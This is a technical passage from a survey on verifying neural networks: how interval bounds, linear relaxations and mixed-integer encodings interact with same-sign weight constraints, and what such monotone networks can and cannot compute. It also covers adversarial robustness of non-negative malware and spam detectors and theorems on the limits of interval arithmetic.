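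The two results are only roughly comparable because Xiao and colleagues used a different kind of verifier from Lin and colleagues. Theirs solves mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear programs where some variables must be whole numbers. These programs get smaller when weights are zero, so sparse weights may help that verifier more than they help Fast-and-Complete. Still, Xiao and colleagues got such a large gain without any rule about signs that shrinkage probably explains a good part of what Lin and colleagues saw.

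A run at $\gamma = 0.5$ would not match the original perfectly, because it would shrink all the weights instead of pushing half of them to zero. A closer control would give each weight a random preferred sign and penalise it heavily for having the opposite sign. Training would again remove about half the weights, but the rest would have mixed signs, as in the middle row of the table on random weights. Any remaining advantage of the same-sign network would then be due to the signs.

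### What Fast-and-Complete computes

In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) describe their verifier, which hardly depends on plain intervals. Lin and colleagues describe the same tool, Fast-and-Complete, as a combination of interval analysis and linear programs. The theorem on same-sign layers would explain the results well if the tool were only that.

It first merges the property into the last layer, so the task is to show that a single output never falls below zero. It then bounds this output by backward linear relaxation, as the CROWN methods do. It computes the interval for each hidden neuron the same way, treating that neuron as the output.

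The tool uses gradient descent to improve the slopes of the lines that bound the ReLUs from below. Better slopes in early layers also narrow the intervals in later ones. A linear program keeps the hidden intervals fixed, so the optimised relaxation sometimes gives tighter bounds than the linear program it replaces.

If the bound is still negative, the tool splits unstable ReLUs (those whose input intervals straddle zero) and bounds hundreds of subproblems at once on a graphics processor. It uses linear programming only as a safeguard, because a subproblem may assume that one neuron is inactive and another active even though no input in the box produces both states, and the relaxation cannot detect the contradiction. Xu and colleagues prove that the search can therefore fail to reach an answer, and that checking the fully split subproblems with linear programs fixes this. In their experiments,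 the tool began using linear programs once there were 12,000 unresolved subproblems.

On the deepest CIFAR-10 network tested, the tool took 82 seconds on average, compared with 2,855 for an older verifier that relied on linear programs and chose its splits by a similar rule. On the most difficult set of properties, it still averaged 634 seconds and left 13% unfinished after an hour. Lin and colleagues set limits of one and two minutes, so they were measuring how many images were easy to verify, and a modest speed-up could allow many more images to finish in time.

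The same-sign theorem adds nothing to such a verifier for linear layers. Li and colleagues note that the linear relaxation of a linear layer is exact, and this holds for weights of any sign. In the earlier example with output weights $(5, -3)$, backward substitution therefore gives the exact range, which IBP does not. The relaxation loses precision only at unstable ReLUs.

Signs do matter there, because they determine which of the two lines the verifier uses. For a lower bound on the output, it uses a ReLU's lower line if the weight that follows is positive and the upper line if that weight is negative. In a network with only non-negative weights, the lower bound of every score therefore uses only lower lines. Each neuron reaches its minimum at the lower corner of the input box. If an unstable ReLU has a lower line of slope 0, that line equals the ReLU at this corner, since both are zero.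 The substituted bound therefore equals the true score at the lower corner. It also reaches its minimum there, because all its coefficients are non-negative, so the lower bound is exact. The upper bound is also exact, because each upper line meets its ReLU at the upper end of the interval.

The slope of the lower line affects how tight the intervals are. Suppose the input $z$ of a ReLU ranges over $[-1, 3]$. A lower line of slope 1 is closer to the ReLU on average than a line of slope 0, but at $z = -1$ it gives $-1$ where the ReLU gives 0. Fast-and-Complete can find slope 0 by gradient descent, so in a non-negative network it can obtain exact intervals for all hidden neurons. IBP computes the same intervals with much less work.

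Same-sign weights can help this verifier, but by less than the comparison with IBP suggests, because its bounds are already tighter and leave less overestimation for matching signs to correct. Xiao and colleagues' digit networks give an idea of the difference. In the third layer, plain interval arithmetic overestimated the number of unstable ReLUs by up to 128.5%. An improved interval method, which keeps track of some of the cancellation, brought this below 36.8%.

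Lin and colleagues do not report how many unstable ReLUs or splits there were for each trained network, counts that would have shown where the time went. Some later training methods, such as the one in *Training Verification-Friendly Neural Networks via Neuron Behavior Consistency*, aim specifically to reduce the number of unstable neurons.

### Non-negative weights and the choice of lines

*Provably Tightest Linear Approximation for Robustness Verification of Sigmoid-like Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) proves a related result for S-shaped activation functions. A verifier must enclose these curves between two lines at every neuron. Developers have proposed several rules for choosing the lines, and many favour lines close to the curve.

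How closely the lines fit is a poor guide to how good the resulting bound is. In a small example with two inputs and two hidden neurons, the lines that enclose the smallest area give a lower bound of $-0.079$ on the margin, so the proof fails. Tangents at the two ends of each interval enclose a larger area but give a bound of $0.177$, so the proof succeeds. A search over all possible lines raises the bound to $0.307$.

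Zhang and colleagues therefore choose the closest lower line that meets the curve at the left end of the interval and the closest upper line that meets it at the right end. Their Theorem 2 states that no other choice gives tighter bounds on the scores if all weights from the second layer onwards are non-negative and all first-layer weights that leave the same input share a sign. In terms of the labels introduced earlier, inputs may be plus or minus, but every other neuron must be plus. No other choice is tighter because, by the argument about corners, these lines touch the curves exactly where the scores reach their extremes.

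Zhang and colleagues tested this on 22 sigmoid networks with non-negative weights. They compared their lines with those of three existing tools by certified radius, the largest perturbation that a verifier can prove harmless. Their lines gave the largest average radius on all 22 networks, between 2.5% and 61% larger than that of the best existing tool. The 251% figure in their abstract compares standard deviations across images, not averages. The networks were not very accurate, at around 90% on MNIST and 40% on CIFAR-10.

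On nine fully connected networks with weights of mixed sign, the same lines gave radii about 5% to 12% smaller than those of the two best rival methods. On eleven convolutional networks, also with mixed signs, they still outperformed the rivals. Zhang and colleagues suggest this may be because shared filters make such networks more nearly monotone. The best way to relax a network therefore depends on the signs of its weights, and a verifier could check them before choosing its lines.

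This comparison holds the network fixed and varies the verifier, so it does not show that same-sign networks are easier to verify. The results do allow a rough comparison of the networks, using the best radius any of the four methods achieved on MNIST.

| Sigmoid network | Non-negative weights | Mixed weights |
|---|---|---|
| 3 layers, width 50 | 0.0105 | 0.0077 |
| 3 layers, width 100 | 0.0139 | 0.0087 |
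| 5 layers, width 100 | 0.0091 | 0.0062 |
| Convolutional, 3 layers, 2 filters | 0.0521 | 0.0607 |
| Convolutional, 4 layers, 5 filters | 0.0505 | 0.0570 |
| Convolutional, 6 layers, 5 filters | 0.0968 | 0.0624 |

The results favour non-negative weights for fully connected networks but are inconsistent for convolutional ones. They should be treated with caution because Zhang and colleagues trained the non-negative networks themselves but took the mixed-sign ones from other groups, so the training differed as well as the signs. The radii are also averaged only over images that each network classified correctly. A less accurate network may get only the easier images right, which could raise its average.

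### Signs in exact encodings

Signs also affect verifiers that encode the whole problem as a mixed-integer program. The usual encoding gives each unstable ReLU a binary variable, which is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. Each additional variable can double the solving time. *SART* (Xu, Zhang and Du, 2026; not the developers of Fast-and-Complete) shows that some of these variables are unnecessary.

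Suppose the solver minimises an output that contains the term $3h$, where $h = \max(0, z)$. The constraints $h \ge 0$ and $h \ge z$ are enough without a binary variable, because minimisation pushes $h$ down to the larger of $0$ and $z$, which is the ReLU's value. If the term is $-3h$, minimisation pushes $h$ up instead, and a binary variable is needed to keep $h$ equal to the ReLU's value. Unstable neurons with positive weights therefore need no binary variables when computing an output's lower bound, and those with negative weights need none when computing its upper bound. Computing both bounds takes half as many binary variables in the last hidden layer as before.

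Xu and colleagues tested the encoding on ordinary digit-recognition networks, whose weights have mixed signs. On a network with five layers of 50 neurons, timeouts fell from 19 to 17 out of 100 images, and the average time on the solved images fell from 255 to 200 seconds. Gains were larger when they treated each hidden layer in turn as if it were the last and passed the tighter bounds forward.

Under their Theorem 4.17, the worst-case time for a fixed number of unstable neurons is lowest when positive and negative weights are equally common, which seems to contradict Lin and colleagues. With ten unstable neurons feeding one output, an even split requires five binary variables for each bound, or at most $2^5 + 2^5 = 64$ cases. If all ten weights are positive, the lower bound needs no binary variables but the upper bound needs ten, which makes $1 + 2^{10} = 1{,}025$ cases.

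Xu and colleagues say they have no empirical evidence yet that balanced networks are easier to verify. The count of cases is misleading for same-sign networks, because it assumes a solver that uses only the signs in the network's last layer. If every layer is non-negative, the upper bound is the output at the upper corner of the box, so a single evaluation replaces the 1,024 cases. The lower bound needs no binary variables in any layer, because minimising the output pushes every hidden neuron down to its true value. The count also assumes a fixed number of unstable neurons, but in practice the number varies, and same-sign training was meant to reduce it.

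The advantage disappears for the margin, which is the correct class's score minus a rival's, just as it does for interval bounds. The subtraction gives some hidden neurons negative weights, so minimising the margin pushes their values up. Those neurons need binary variables again, and the unstable neurons in earlier layers that feed them may too.

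## Which functions can a same-sign network still compute?

Under a strong penalty, Lin and colleagues' networks lost much of their accuracy, possibly because a network without negative weights can compute far fewer functions. How many fewer depends on whether all layers have the same sign and whether the task needs a single output or a comparison of several.

### When every weight is non-negative

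Suppose the penalty makes every weight non-negative and every activation is a ReLU. Each output is then monotone, as the argument about corners showed. It is also convex, meaning that a straight line between two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Linear functions are convex. Adding convex functions with non-negative weights gives another convex function, and so does taking the larger of a convex function and zero. The network performs no other operations, so every neuron's output is convex.

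Monotonicity rules out exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. Switching on the first input raises the output from 0 to 1, but then switching on the second as well would have to lower it back to 0.

Convexity rules out functions that rise quickly and then level off. Mikulincer and Reichman (2024), in *Size and depth of monotone neural networks*, give the example of $\sqrt{x}$ between 0 and 1. Suppose a network $N$ is within $\tfrac18$ of the correct value at both ends. Convexity then limits its value at $x = \tfrac14$:

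$$N(\tfrac14) \;\le\; \tfrac34 N(0) + \tfrac14 N(1) \;<\; \tfrac34\cdot\tfrac18 + \tfrac14\cdot\tfrac98 = \tfrac38 .$$

The correct value is $\tfrac12$, so the network is more than $\tfrac18$ too low there. Extra neurons or layers cannot help.

Sartor and colleagues saw the same failure in training. Their test function, $\cos(x) + x$, is non-decreasing but not convex. With non-negative weights, a ReLU network could not fit it, and a sigmoid network fit it but learned slowly. A network using their activation switch learned it fastest.

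### The slopes can only grow

In *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs*, Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove a stricter limit involving the gradient, the list of the output's slopes with respect to each input.

In a ReLU network, the slope of the output with respect to an input is the sum of the products of the weights along each path between them that passes only through active neurons. If all weights are non-negative, none of these products is negative, and raising an input can switch neurons on but never off. So raising one or more inputs never decreases any slope.

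The maximum of two numbers breaks this rule, although it is both monotone and convex. At $(0.5, 0.4)$ it equals $x_1$, so its slopes are $(1, 0)$. At $(0.6, 0.7)$, which is higher in both coordinates, it equals $x_2$ and its slopes are $(0, 1)$, so the slope for $x_1$ has fallen from 1 to 0.

A non-negative network cannot even approximate the maximum well. If a function $F$ has slopes that only grow, raising $x_1$ from 0 to 1 must add at least as much when $x_2 = 1$ as when $x_2 = 0$:

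$$F(1,1) - F(0,1) \;\ge\; F(1,0) - F(0,0).$$

For the maximum, the left side is 0 and the right side is 1. If $F$ is within $\delta$ of the maximum at all four corners, then for $F$ the left side is at most $2\delta$ and the right side is at least $1 - 2\delta$, so $\delta$ must be at least $\tfrac14$. The linear function $\tfrac12 x_1 + \tfrac12 x_2 + \tfrac14$ has a worst error of exactly $\tfrac14$ on the unit square, so no non-negative network of any size has a smaller worst error there than a single linear layer.

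This calculation concerns the largest error. Bakaev and colleagues prove that the average error over the square also has a positive lower bound, about a thousandth, that holds for every width and depth.

The maximum has the same values at the corners as logical "or", so the inequality also excludes "or". A non-negative ReLU network can still compute logical "and", as $\max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$. Its inputs can reinforce each other, but one can't substitute for another. A digit classifier might well need such substitution, for example to recognise a stroke that can appear in either of two places.

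The limit comes from combining non-negative weights with ReLUs, not from requiring exact bounds. Max pooling computes the maximum directly, and IBP stays exact when a same-sign network uses it.

Nobody has yet fully described the functions that non-negative ReLU networks can compute. Monotonicity, convexity and growing slopes are all necessary. For piecewise linear functions of two inputs that scale with their inputs (doubling the inputs doubles the output), Bakaev and colleagues show that these conditions are also sufficient. With three inputs they are not. The function

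$$\max\bigl(\max(0,x_1) + \max(0,x_2),\;\; x_1 + x_2 + x_3\bigr)$$

meets all three conditions, but no non-negative ReLU network computes it.

Allowing mixed signs in the first layer removes the limit on the slopes. Input-convex networks, which allow mixed signs there, can compute every convex piecewise linear function. For instance, they can compute the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ as $x_2 + \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2)$. But $x_2$ then reaches the output by one positive and one negative path, so IBP is no longer exact. On the unit square, IBP bounds this expression between 0 and 2, while the exact range is 0 to 1.

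### Some functions need many more layers

Even a function that a non-negative network can compute may require a much deeper network. Bakaev and colleagues define a sequence of functions by $m_0 = 0$ and

$$m_n = \max(0,\; x_n + m_{n-1}).$$

We can think of $m_n$ as the level of an initially empty tank after $n$ additions or withdrawals $x_1, \dots, x_n$. A withdrawal larger than the current level empties the tank.

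The formula translates directly into a non-negative network with $n$ hidden layers. Their Theorem 7 states that no non-negative ReLU network with fewer hidden layers computes $m_n$, however wide it is. An unrestricted network needs only two hidden layers, because Brunck and others proved in 2026 that two suffice for every continuous piecewise linear function.

The proof represents each function by a solid whose corners are the gradients of the function's linear pieces. Adding functions adds their solids, and applying a ReLU extends a solid to include the origin. The solid for $m_n$ is a simplex (a triangle, a tetrahedron or a higher-dimensional counterpart), and adding solids of other shapes cannot produce a simplex, so the last useful step must have been a ReLU. The face of the simplex opposite the origin has the shape of the solid for $m_{n-1}$, and the same argument applies to that face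 with one fewer layer.

The theorem covers only exact computation. A shallower non-negative network might still approximate $m_n$ closely. The unrestricted network with two hidden layers may have to be very wide.

### Letting the sign differ between layers

If some same-sign layers are non-positive, the network can compute a function that levels off:

$$b - \max\bigl(0,\; b - c\,\max(0,\; x - x_0)\bigr), \qquad b, c > 0.$$

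The three layers have weights $1$, $-c$ and $-1$. The output is 0 up to $x_0$, then rises with slope $c$ until it reaches $b$, and stays there. A larger $c$ brings the output closer to a step function.

With $b = 1$, $c = 10$ and $x_0 = 0.5$, let $x$ range over $[0.4, 0.55]$. IBP gives $[0, 0.05]$ for the first hidden neuron, $[0.5, 1]$ for the second and $[0, 0.5]$ for the output. The output is $0$ at $x = 0.4$ and $0.5$ at $x = 0.55$, so its bounds are exact.

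The same idea gives the logical "or" that non-negative weights exclude. The function

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - c\max(0, x_1 - t) - c\max(0, x_2 - t)\bigr)$$

is 0 if neither input exceeds $t$, and 1 if at least one of them exceeds it by $1/c$ or more. Now take $c = 10$ and average ten copies with $t = 0, 0.1, \dots, 0.9$. The result is within 0.05 of the maximum of $x_1$ and $x_2$ everywhere on the unit square. At $(0.5, 0.4)$ and $(0.6, 0.7)$ it gives exactly 0.5 and 0.7. This network has 30 hidden neurons and weights of $1$, $-10$ and $-0.1$ in its three layers, so its IBP bounds are exact. A network with only non-negative weights has a worst error of at least 0.25, five times as large, no matter how many neurons it has.

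Sartor and colleagues prove in Proposition 3.11 that ReLU networks with three hidden layers and an output layer can approximate every monotone function when all their weights are non-positive. Each of the four layers of weights reverses the direction of the input's effect, and because the number of reversals is even, the outputs rise with the inputs.

It may seem odd that non-positive weights allow so much more than non-negative ones. The reason is that two neighbouring non-positive layers reflect the ReLU between them, as noted earlier. For non-negative matrices $A$ and $B$,

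$$-A\,\max(0,\; -Bx + b) \;=\; A\,\min(0,\; Bx - b).$$

The ReLU is flat on the left and bends upwards, while $\min(0, z)$ is flat on the right and bends downwards. A network with non-positive weights throughout is equivalent to one with non-negative weights whose hidden layers alternate between these two functions. It can therefore bend its output in both directions and is no longer limited to convex functions.

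The proof builds a network that passes through any finite set of data points from a monotone function. If one point has a higher target value than another, it is higher in at least one coordinate, so a steep neuron in the first hidden layer can separate the two. The second hidden layer combines these cuts into regions, each containing one chosen point and no point with a lower target value. The third hidden layer uses these regions to form sets of all points up to a given target value, and the output layer adds up the increases from one target value to the next.

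The steps in this construction become sharp only as the weights grow without limit, so the result does not guarantee that moderate weights are enough or that training will find a suitable network.

Lin and colleagues' uniform penalty restricts the network more than exact bounds require. It pushes every layer towards non-negative weights, and so pushes the network towards convex functions, whose slopes never decrease. The same theorem would justify a penalty that pushes some layers towards negative weights, which would let the network approximate any monotone function.

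### The cost in neurons

Mikulincer and Reichman studied networks of threshold neurons, which output 1 if their weighted sum reaches a threshold and 0 otherwise. This function is flat on both sides of the threshold, so non-negative weights do not make these networks convex. Four layers of weights are again enough to approximate every continuous monotone function on the unit cube. The best earlier construction needed one more layer than the number of inputs.

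Unrestricted threshold networks need only two layers of weights, but monotone ones need more than two. For example, suppose the output should be 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$, $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$. A monotone function can take these values, because neither $(2,0)$ nor $(0,2)$ is at least as high as $(1,1)$ in both coordinates. But any hidden neuron that is active at $(1,1)$ is also active at $(2,0)$ or $(0,2)$. If its weight for $x_1$ is the larger one, its weighted sum is at least as large at $(2,0)$ as at $(1,1)$, and otherwise the same is true at $(0,2)$. Each neuron that raises the output at $(1,1)$ therefore also raises it at a point where it should stay at 0.

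For a function of $d$ inputs whose slope is at most $L$, the construction achieves an error of $\varepsilon$ with

$$(d+2)\left(\frac{L\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

neurons. With $L = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 800 neurons for two inputs and about $10^{16}$ for ten. This is only an upper limit, and unrestricted networks can also need enormous numbers of neurons for arbitrary functions.

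Theorem 6 of Mikulincer and Reichman shows that requiring non-negative weights can force a network to be much larger, even when the function it approximates is monotone. They construct a monotone function that an unrestricted threshold network can approximate to any fixed accuracy with polynomially many neurons in $d$. A network with non-negative weights needs at least $e^{d^\alpha}$ neurons, for some constant $\alpha > 0$, even to keep its error below $\tfrac12$.

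The function comes from the theory of logic circuits. Éva Tardos had found that small circuits can compute it if they contain "not" gates, but that circuits with only "and" and "or" need exponentially many gates. Negation can therefore greatly reduce the number of gates needed, even for a monotone function. The theorem covers threshold neurons, not ReLUs. But similar lower bounds exist for circuits whose gates compute arbitrary monotone functions of real numbers, so same-sign ReLU networks probably have the same limitation.

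Monotone networks can also need more neurons to fit data. For some monotone sets of $n$ points, a monotone threshold network needs $n$ neurons in its first layer to match every point, while deep unrestricted networks can do it with a number of neurons proportional to $\sqrt n$.

### Why classifiers can still work

A classifier compares scores, and the difference between two monotone scores need not be monotone, as in the earlier example with an exact score for each class. Exclusive-or is easy to compute if the network has one score for "different" and another for "same". Let the hidden neurons be $h_1 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2)$ and $h_2 = \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2 - 1)$.

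| Input | Score for "different": $h_1$ | Score for "same": $2h_2 + 0.5$ | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0,0)$ | 0 | 0.5 | same |
| $(1,0)$ or $(0,1)$ | 1 | 0.5 | different |
| $(1,1)$ | 2 | 2.5 | same |

All the weights are non-negative, and every prediction is correct.

The sign constraint on the last layer does not limit which predictions a classifier can make. If that layer has negative weights, we can take each hidden neuron and add the same constant to its weights for all classes, large enough to make them non-negative. Every class score then changes by the same amount, so the differences between scores stay the same, and so do the softmax probabilities, which depend only on those differences.

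This trick is closely related to a result in Chorowski and Zurada's *Learning Understandable Neural Networks With Nonnegative Weight Constraints* (2015), an early study that used the constraint to make networks easier to interpret. According to Fleshman, Raff and colleagues' *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), Chorowski and Zurada proved that a non-negative network with a softmax output has an unconstrained equivalent.

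The hidden layers are less restrictive than they look, too. Suppose the margin should equal $x_1x_2$. We can write

$$x_1x_2 = \tfrac12(x_1+x_2)^2 - \tfrac12x_1^2 - \tfrac12x_2^2 .$$

Each square depends on a sum of inputs with non-negative weights, and a weighted sum of ReLUs can approximate it. Terms with a plus sign go into the correct class's score, and terms with a minus sign go into its rival's. Every polynomial has a similar decomposition, and polynomials can approximate any continuous function on a box. A wide enough classifier with non-negative weights can therefore approximate any continuous margin, even with a single hidden layer.

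This freedom has a price in verification, because the subtraction that restores the missing minus signs also brings interval error back into the margin.

Soft constraints also leave some small negative weights, and a network with only small negative weights is not necessarily close to monotone, because larger weights elsewhere can amplify their effect. For example, the single output $h_1 - 2h_2$ computes exclusive-or with one negative weight. If we multiply the bias and incoming weights of $h_2$ by 4, we can shrink that weight from $-2$ to $-0.5$ without changing the function. This rescaling can reduce Lin and colleagues' penalty, which applies mainly to negative weights.

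### How much accuracy do non-negative networks lose?

Zimmermann and Loho's comparison is the cleanest for image classifiers because they constrained every layer. They trained each network on MNIST ten times and reported the median accuracy.

| Network | Unrestricted | First layer free, others non-negative | All layers non-negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 98.39% | 98.36% | 98.30% |
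| Convolutional | 99.19% | 99.16% | 98.50% |

The fully connected networks lost almost no accuracy. The convolutional network's error rate nearly doubled, from 0.81% to 1.50%, but leaving the first layer's weights unconstrained reversed almost all of the increase. This suggests that the extra errors came from forcing every score to rise with every pixel, not from convexity.

These networks replaced ReLUs with maxout units, which output the largest of several weighted sums. A maxout unit with non-negative weights can compute the maximum of two inputs, so the limit on growing slopes does not apply. Same-sign ReLU networks might do somewhat worse.

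Fleshman and colleagues also found small losses on images. Accuracy fell from 99.2% to 98.6% on MNIST, from 92.3% to 91.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 72.2% to 71.7% on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. But they constrained only the final fully connected layers, after training the whole network normally. They note that training non-negative networks from scratch often gives lower accuracy. Their results are therefore weak evidence about networks in which the weights of every layer share a single sign.

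Studies in other fields also find that the loss of accuracy is small on easy tasks and that depth makes training harder. In a model of neural circuits, *Non-negative connectivity causes bow-tie architecture in neural circuits* reports a test accuracy of 99.64% without the constraint and slightly less with it. The constraint also slowed learning a little. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* describes the loss from its soft penalty as minute. By contrast, *Constrained Hebbian Learning Supports Efficient Representational Allocation under Structural Constraints* (2026) reports that deep networks with strictly non-negative weights had much more severe optimisation and stability problems than the other methods it compared.

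For some tasks, designers want the network to be monotone. For example, a heavier car should not get a better predicted fuel economy. Sartor and colleagues compared monotone networks on five such datasets, where only some of the inputs have a known direction. On fuel economy, a plain sigmoid network with non-negative weights had a mean squared error of 10.31, and their activation switch reduced it to 7.34. On heart disease, accuracy rose from 89% to 94%. The two methods performed similarly on the other three datasets. The comparison includes no unrestricted neural network, so it cannot show how much accuracy is lost by requiring monotonicity, but it shows that some of the loss comes from how a designer enforces it.

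Monotonicity suits the purpose of malware detection better than it suits the data. A malware author can easily add harmless-looking content to a file, but removing the harmful parts may break the program. Fleshman and colleagues therefore trained detectors with non-negative weights, so that no added feature could make a file look safer. They did the same for spam filters, which spammers can fool by adding words typical of legitimate email.

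| Detector | Accuracy, unrestricted | Accuracy, non-negative |
|---|---|---|
| Malware, neural network on raw bytes | 94.1% | 89.4% |
| Malware, linear model on byte sequences | 95.5% | 91.1% |
| Spam, linear model, 2006 emails | 96.5% | 82.6% |
| Spam, linear model, 2007 emails | 99.7% | 93.6% |

The losses are far larger than on images. One reason is that these detectors compare a single score with a fixed threshold, so no second score can restore the missing directions. The non-negative detectors therefore cannot use evidence that a file is harmless. With non-negative weights, the neural network missed 11.2% of the malware instead of 2.8%, while the share of its alarms that were correct hardly changed. Three of the four detectors are linear models, so the table gives only a rough idea of what a deep same-sign network would lose.

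The ranking reversed under attack. When Fleshman and colleagues appended an unused section of harmless-looking bytes to malicious files, 95.4% of the files evaded the ordinary network but only 0.6% evaded the non-negative one. They traced the remaining evasions to the marker that pads short files to a fixed length. The non-negative network had learned to count this padding as slight evidence of malware, and the added section replaced some of it. Adding 41 harmless-looking byte sequences to malicious files always got them past the ordinary version of the linear malware model, but could not get any past the non-negative version.

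A same-sign network with a single score also avoids the margin problem, because the margin is the score minus its threshold, and IBP bounds it exactly. If an attacker can only raise the inputs, the original file has the lowest possible score, so one ordinary evaluation proves the property.

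## Is expressiveness lost to the sign constraint or to interval bounds themselves?

There are many functions that same-sign networks cannot compute. For some of these functions, the sign constraint is not the reason, because no ReLU network can compute them with exact IBP bounds. In this section, bounds are exact if, on every input box, they equal the function's range, and nearly exact if both endpoints are within a chosen $\delta$ of that range's endpoints. The distinction matters because every continuous function has a network with nearly exact bounds.

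### The absolute value

A network can compute $|x|$ as $\max(0,x) + \max(0,-x)$. On $[-1,1]$, IBP gives $[0,1]$ for each term and $[0,2]$ for the sum, while the exact range is $[0,1]$. One repair is to cap the result at 1 with another ReLU:

$$1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - \max(0,x) - \max(0,-x)\bigr).$$

This still equals $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$, and IBP now gives $[0,1]$ there. But IBP also gives $[0,1]$ on the smaller box $[-0.5, 0.5]$, where the exact range is $[0, 0.5]$.

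Every other ReLU network that computes $|x|$ also has loose IBP bounds on some box. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021) prove in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* that if a ReLU network has the same output $y$ at two different inputs, then the IBP bounds include $y$ for some box strictly inside the smallest box around those inputs. Since $|x|$ is 1 at both $-1$ and $1$, the bounds include 1 for some box $[a,b]$ with $-1 < a \le b < 1$, even though $|x|$ is below 1 everywhere on that box.

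With a single input, the proof is short. Take any neuron that has the same value $y$ at $-1$ and at $1$.

- If the neuron is a weighted sum whose terms differ between the two inputs, some terms are larger at $-1$ and others at $1$. IBP adds up the larger value of every term for its upper bound and the smaller value for its lower bound. So $y$ lies strictly inside the interval, and it stays there if the box shrinks slightly.
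- If the neuron is a ReLU that receives two different values and returns the same one, it returns zero, and at least one of the values is negative. The ReLU then also returns zero at nearby points inside the box.
- If everything the neuron receives is already the same at both inputs, the problem carries over from the earlier neurons.

### One input: exact bounds allow only one direction

The theorem excludes every function of one input that both rises and falls. Such a function has two inputs with the same output, and the inputs between them either all give higher outputs or all give lower ones. The argument for $|x|$ applies to those two inputs.

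A network with exact bounds cannot approximate $|x|$ well. Its output at 0 must lie between its outputs at $-1$ and $1$, so its maximum error on $[-1,1]$ is at least $\tfrac12$, which a constant output of $\tfrac12$ already achieves.

Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, prove that every monotone piecewise linear function on an interval has a ReLU network with exact IBP bounds. They add up ramps that level off, using the same three-layer construction as in the previous section. Within each layer, all the ramps use weights of the same sign, so the network also satisfies the sign constraint.

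With one input and one output, then, requiring one sign per layer costs nothing that exactness has not already cost.

With several inputs, the theorem still applies along each axis. If we hold the other inputs fixed, the output of an exactly bounded network cannot switch between increasing and decreasing as the remaining input rises.

### Three points that defeat every network

Mirman and colleagues turn the theorem into a result about classification. Their dataset has three points on a line, with $-2$ and $2$ in the negative class and $0$ in the positive class. They require IBP to prove robustness around each point for every radius below 1, which is half the distance between neighbouring points.

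The output would have to be positive between $-1$ and $1$ and negative just outside. By continuity it would be zero at both $-1$ and $1$, and the theorem gives a box strictly between them whose IBP bounds include zero. The IBP proof therefore fails for some radius below 1, whatever the network's size, depth or weight signs.

The requirement to cover every radius is essential, because four ReLUs are enough for any single radius $r$ below 1. Let $s_1$ be a ramp that rises from 0 to 1 between $-2+r$ and $-r$, and $s_2$ one that rises from 0 to 1 between $r$ and $2-r$. The output $s_1 - s_2 - \tfrac12$ is constant on each of the three boxes, so IBP is exact there and all three proofs succeed. However, the ramps have slope $1/(2-2r)$, which is 5 at $r = 0.9$ and 50 at $r = 0.99$.

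Depth also matters. For points spaced 2 apart with alternating classes, Mirman and colleagues prove that IBP cannot certify radius $\alpha$ for any network with one hidden layer once there are $\lceil 2/\alpha \rceil + 5$ points, which is nine points at $\alpha = 0.5$. A ReLU in a single hidden layer keeps growing after it switches on, so at distant points IBP must add large terms that cancel. In the ramps, a second ReLU stops the growth, so two hidden layers are enough to certify any number of points at a fixed radius below 1.

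Mirman and colleagues suggest that their results explain why provably robust networks are so much less accurate than ordinary ones. They put the best certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at about 60%, compared with an ordinary accuracy above 95%. The three-point result only weakly supports this explanation, because benchmarks require proofs at one fixed radius.

### Nearly exact bounds for every continuous function

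The repaired formula for $|x|$ used one cap at 1. Cutting the function into $K$ slices of height $1/K$ and capping each slice separately gives

$$\frac1K \sum_{k=0}^{K-1} \Bigl[\,1 - \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - K\max(0,\, x - \tfrac kK) - K\max(0,\, -x - \tfrac kK)\bigr)\Bigr].$$

This equals $|x|$ on $[-1,1]$ for every $K$. The IBP error is at most $1/(2K)$ on any box in $[-1,1]$, because only the slice that contains the maximum can be wrong. The error is at most 0.05 with 10 slices (30 ReLUs) and at most 0.005 with 100 slices (300 ReLUs). For every $K$, some box still has a nonzero error, as the theorem requires.

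Slices also work in general. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, prove that for every continuous function $f$ on a closed and bounded set, and every $\delta > 0$, there is a ReLU network whose IBP bounds $[l', u']$ satisfy

$$|l' - \min f| \le \delta, \qquad |u' - \max f| \le \delta$$

on every box in the set. These bounds always enclose the network's own outputs, but they can fall slightly short of the range of $f$, which the network only approximates.

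The construction divides the range of $f$ into slices of height $\delta/2$. Each slice has a subnetwork that outputs about 1 where $f$ is above the slice and 0 where $f$ is below. To build each subnetwork, Baader, Mirman and Vechev lay a fine grid over the inputs. For every box of grid cells on which $f$ is above the slice, they add a bump, a small network that outputs 1 on the box and drops to 0 before the next grid points. A ReLU caps the sum of the bumps at 1.

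If $f$ is well above a slice everywhere on an input box, one of that slice's bumps covers the whole box. That bump has a lower bound of 1, and the cap removes whatever the other bumps add. If $f$ is well below the slice, all the slice's bumps are exactly 0 on the box. Slices between the minimum and maximum of $f$ on the box take both 0 and 1. Only the few slices next to the minimum or maximum can loosen the bounds.

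The construction needs bumps for boxes of every size, not just one bump per grid cell. If an input box straddles two cells, neither cell's bump fully covers it, so both lower bounds would be 0, even though at least one bump is on at every point in the box. With ten cells along each of $d$ inputs, there are up to $55^d$ boxes, which is 3,025 for two inputs and more than $10^{1364}$ for a 784-pixel image.

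### Why nobody can build these networks efficiently

According to Baader, Mirman and Vechev, for any trained network there is another network that is about as accurate, and IBP can certify it almost as well as a complete verifier can certify the original. If training doesn't find this second network, either the chosen architecture is too small or the optimiser has failed.

*Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks* (Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues, 2020) extends the theorem to most common activation functions, including the sigmoid. It also reduces the number of ReLUs per bump from $10d-3$ to $4d+2$, but the number of bumps remains exponential in $d$.

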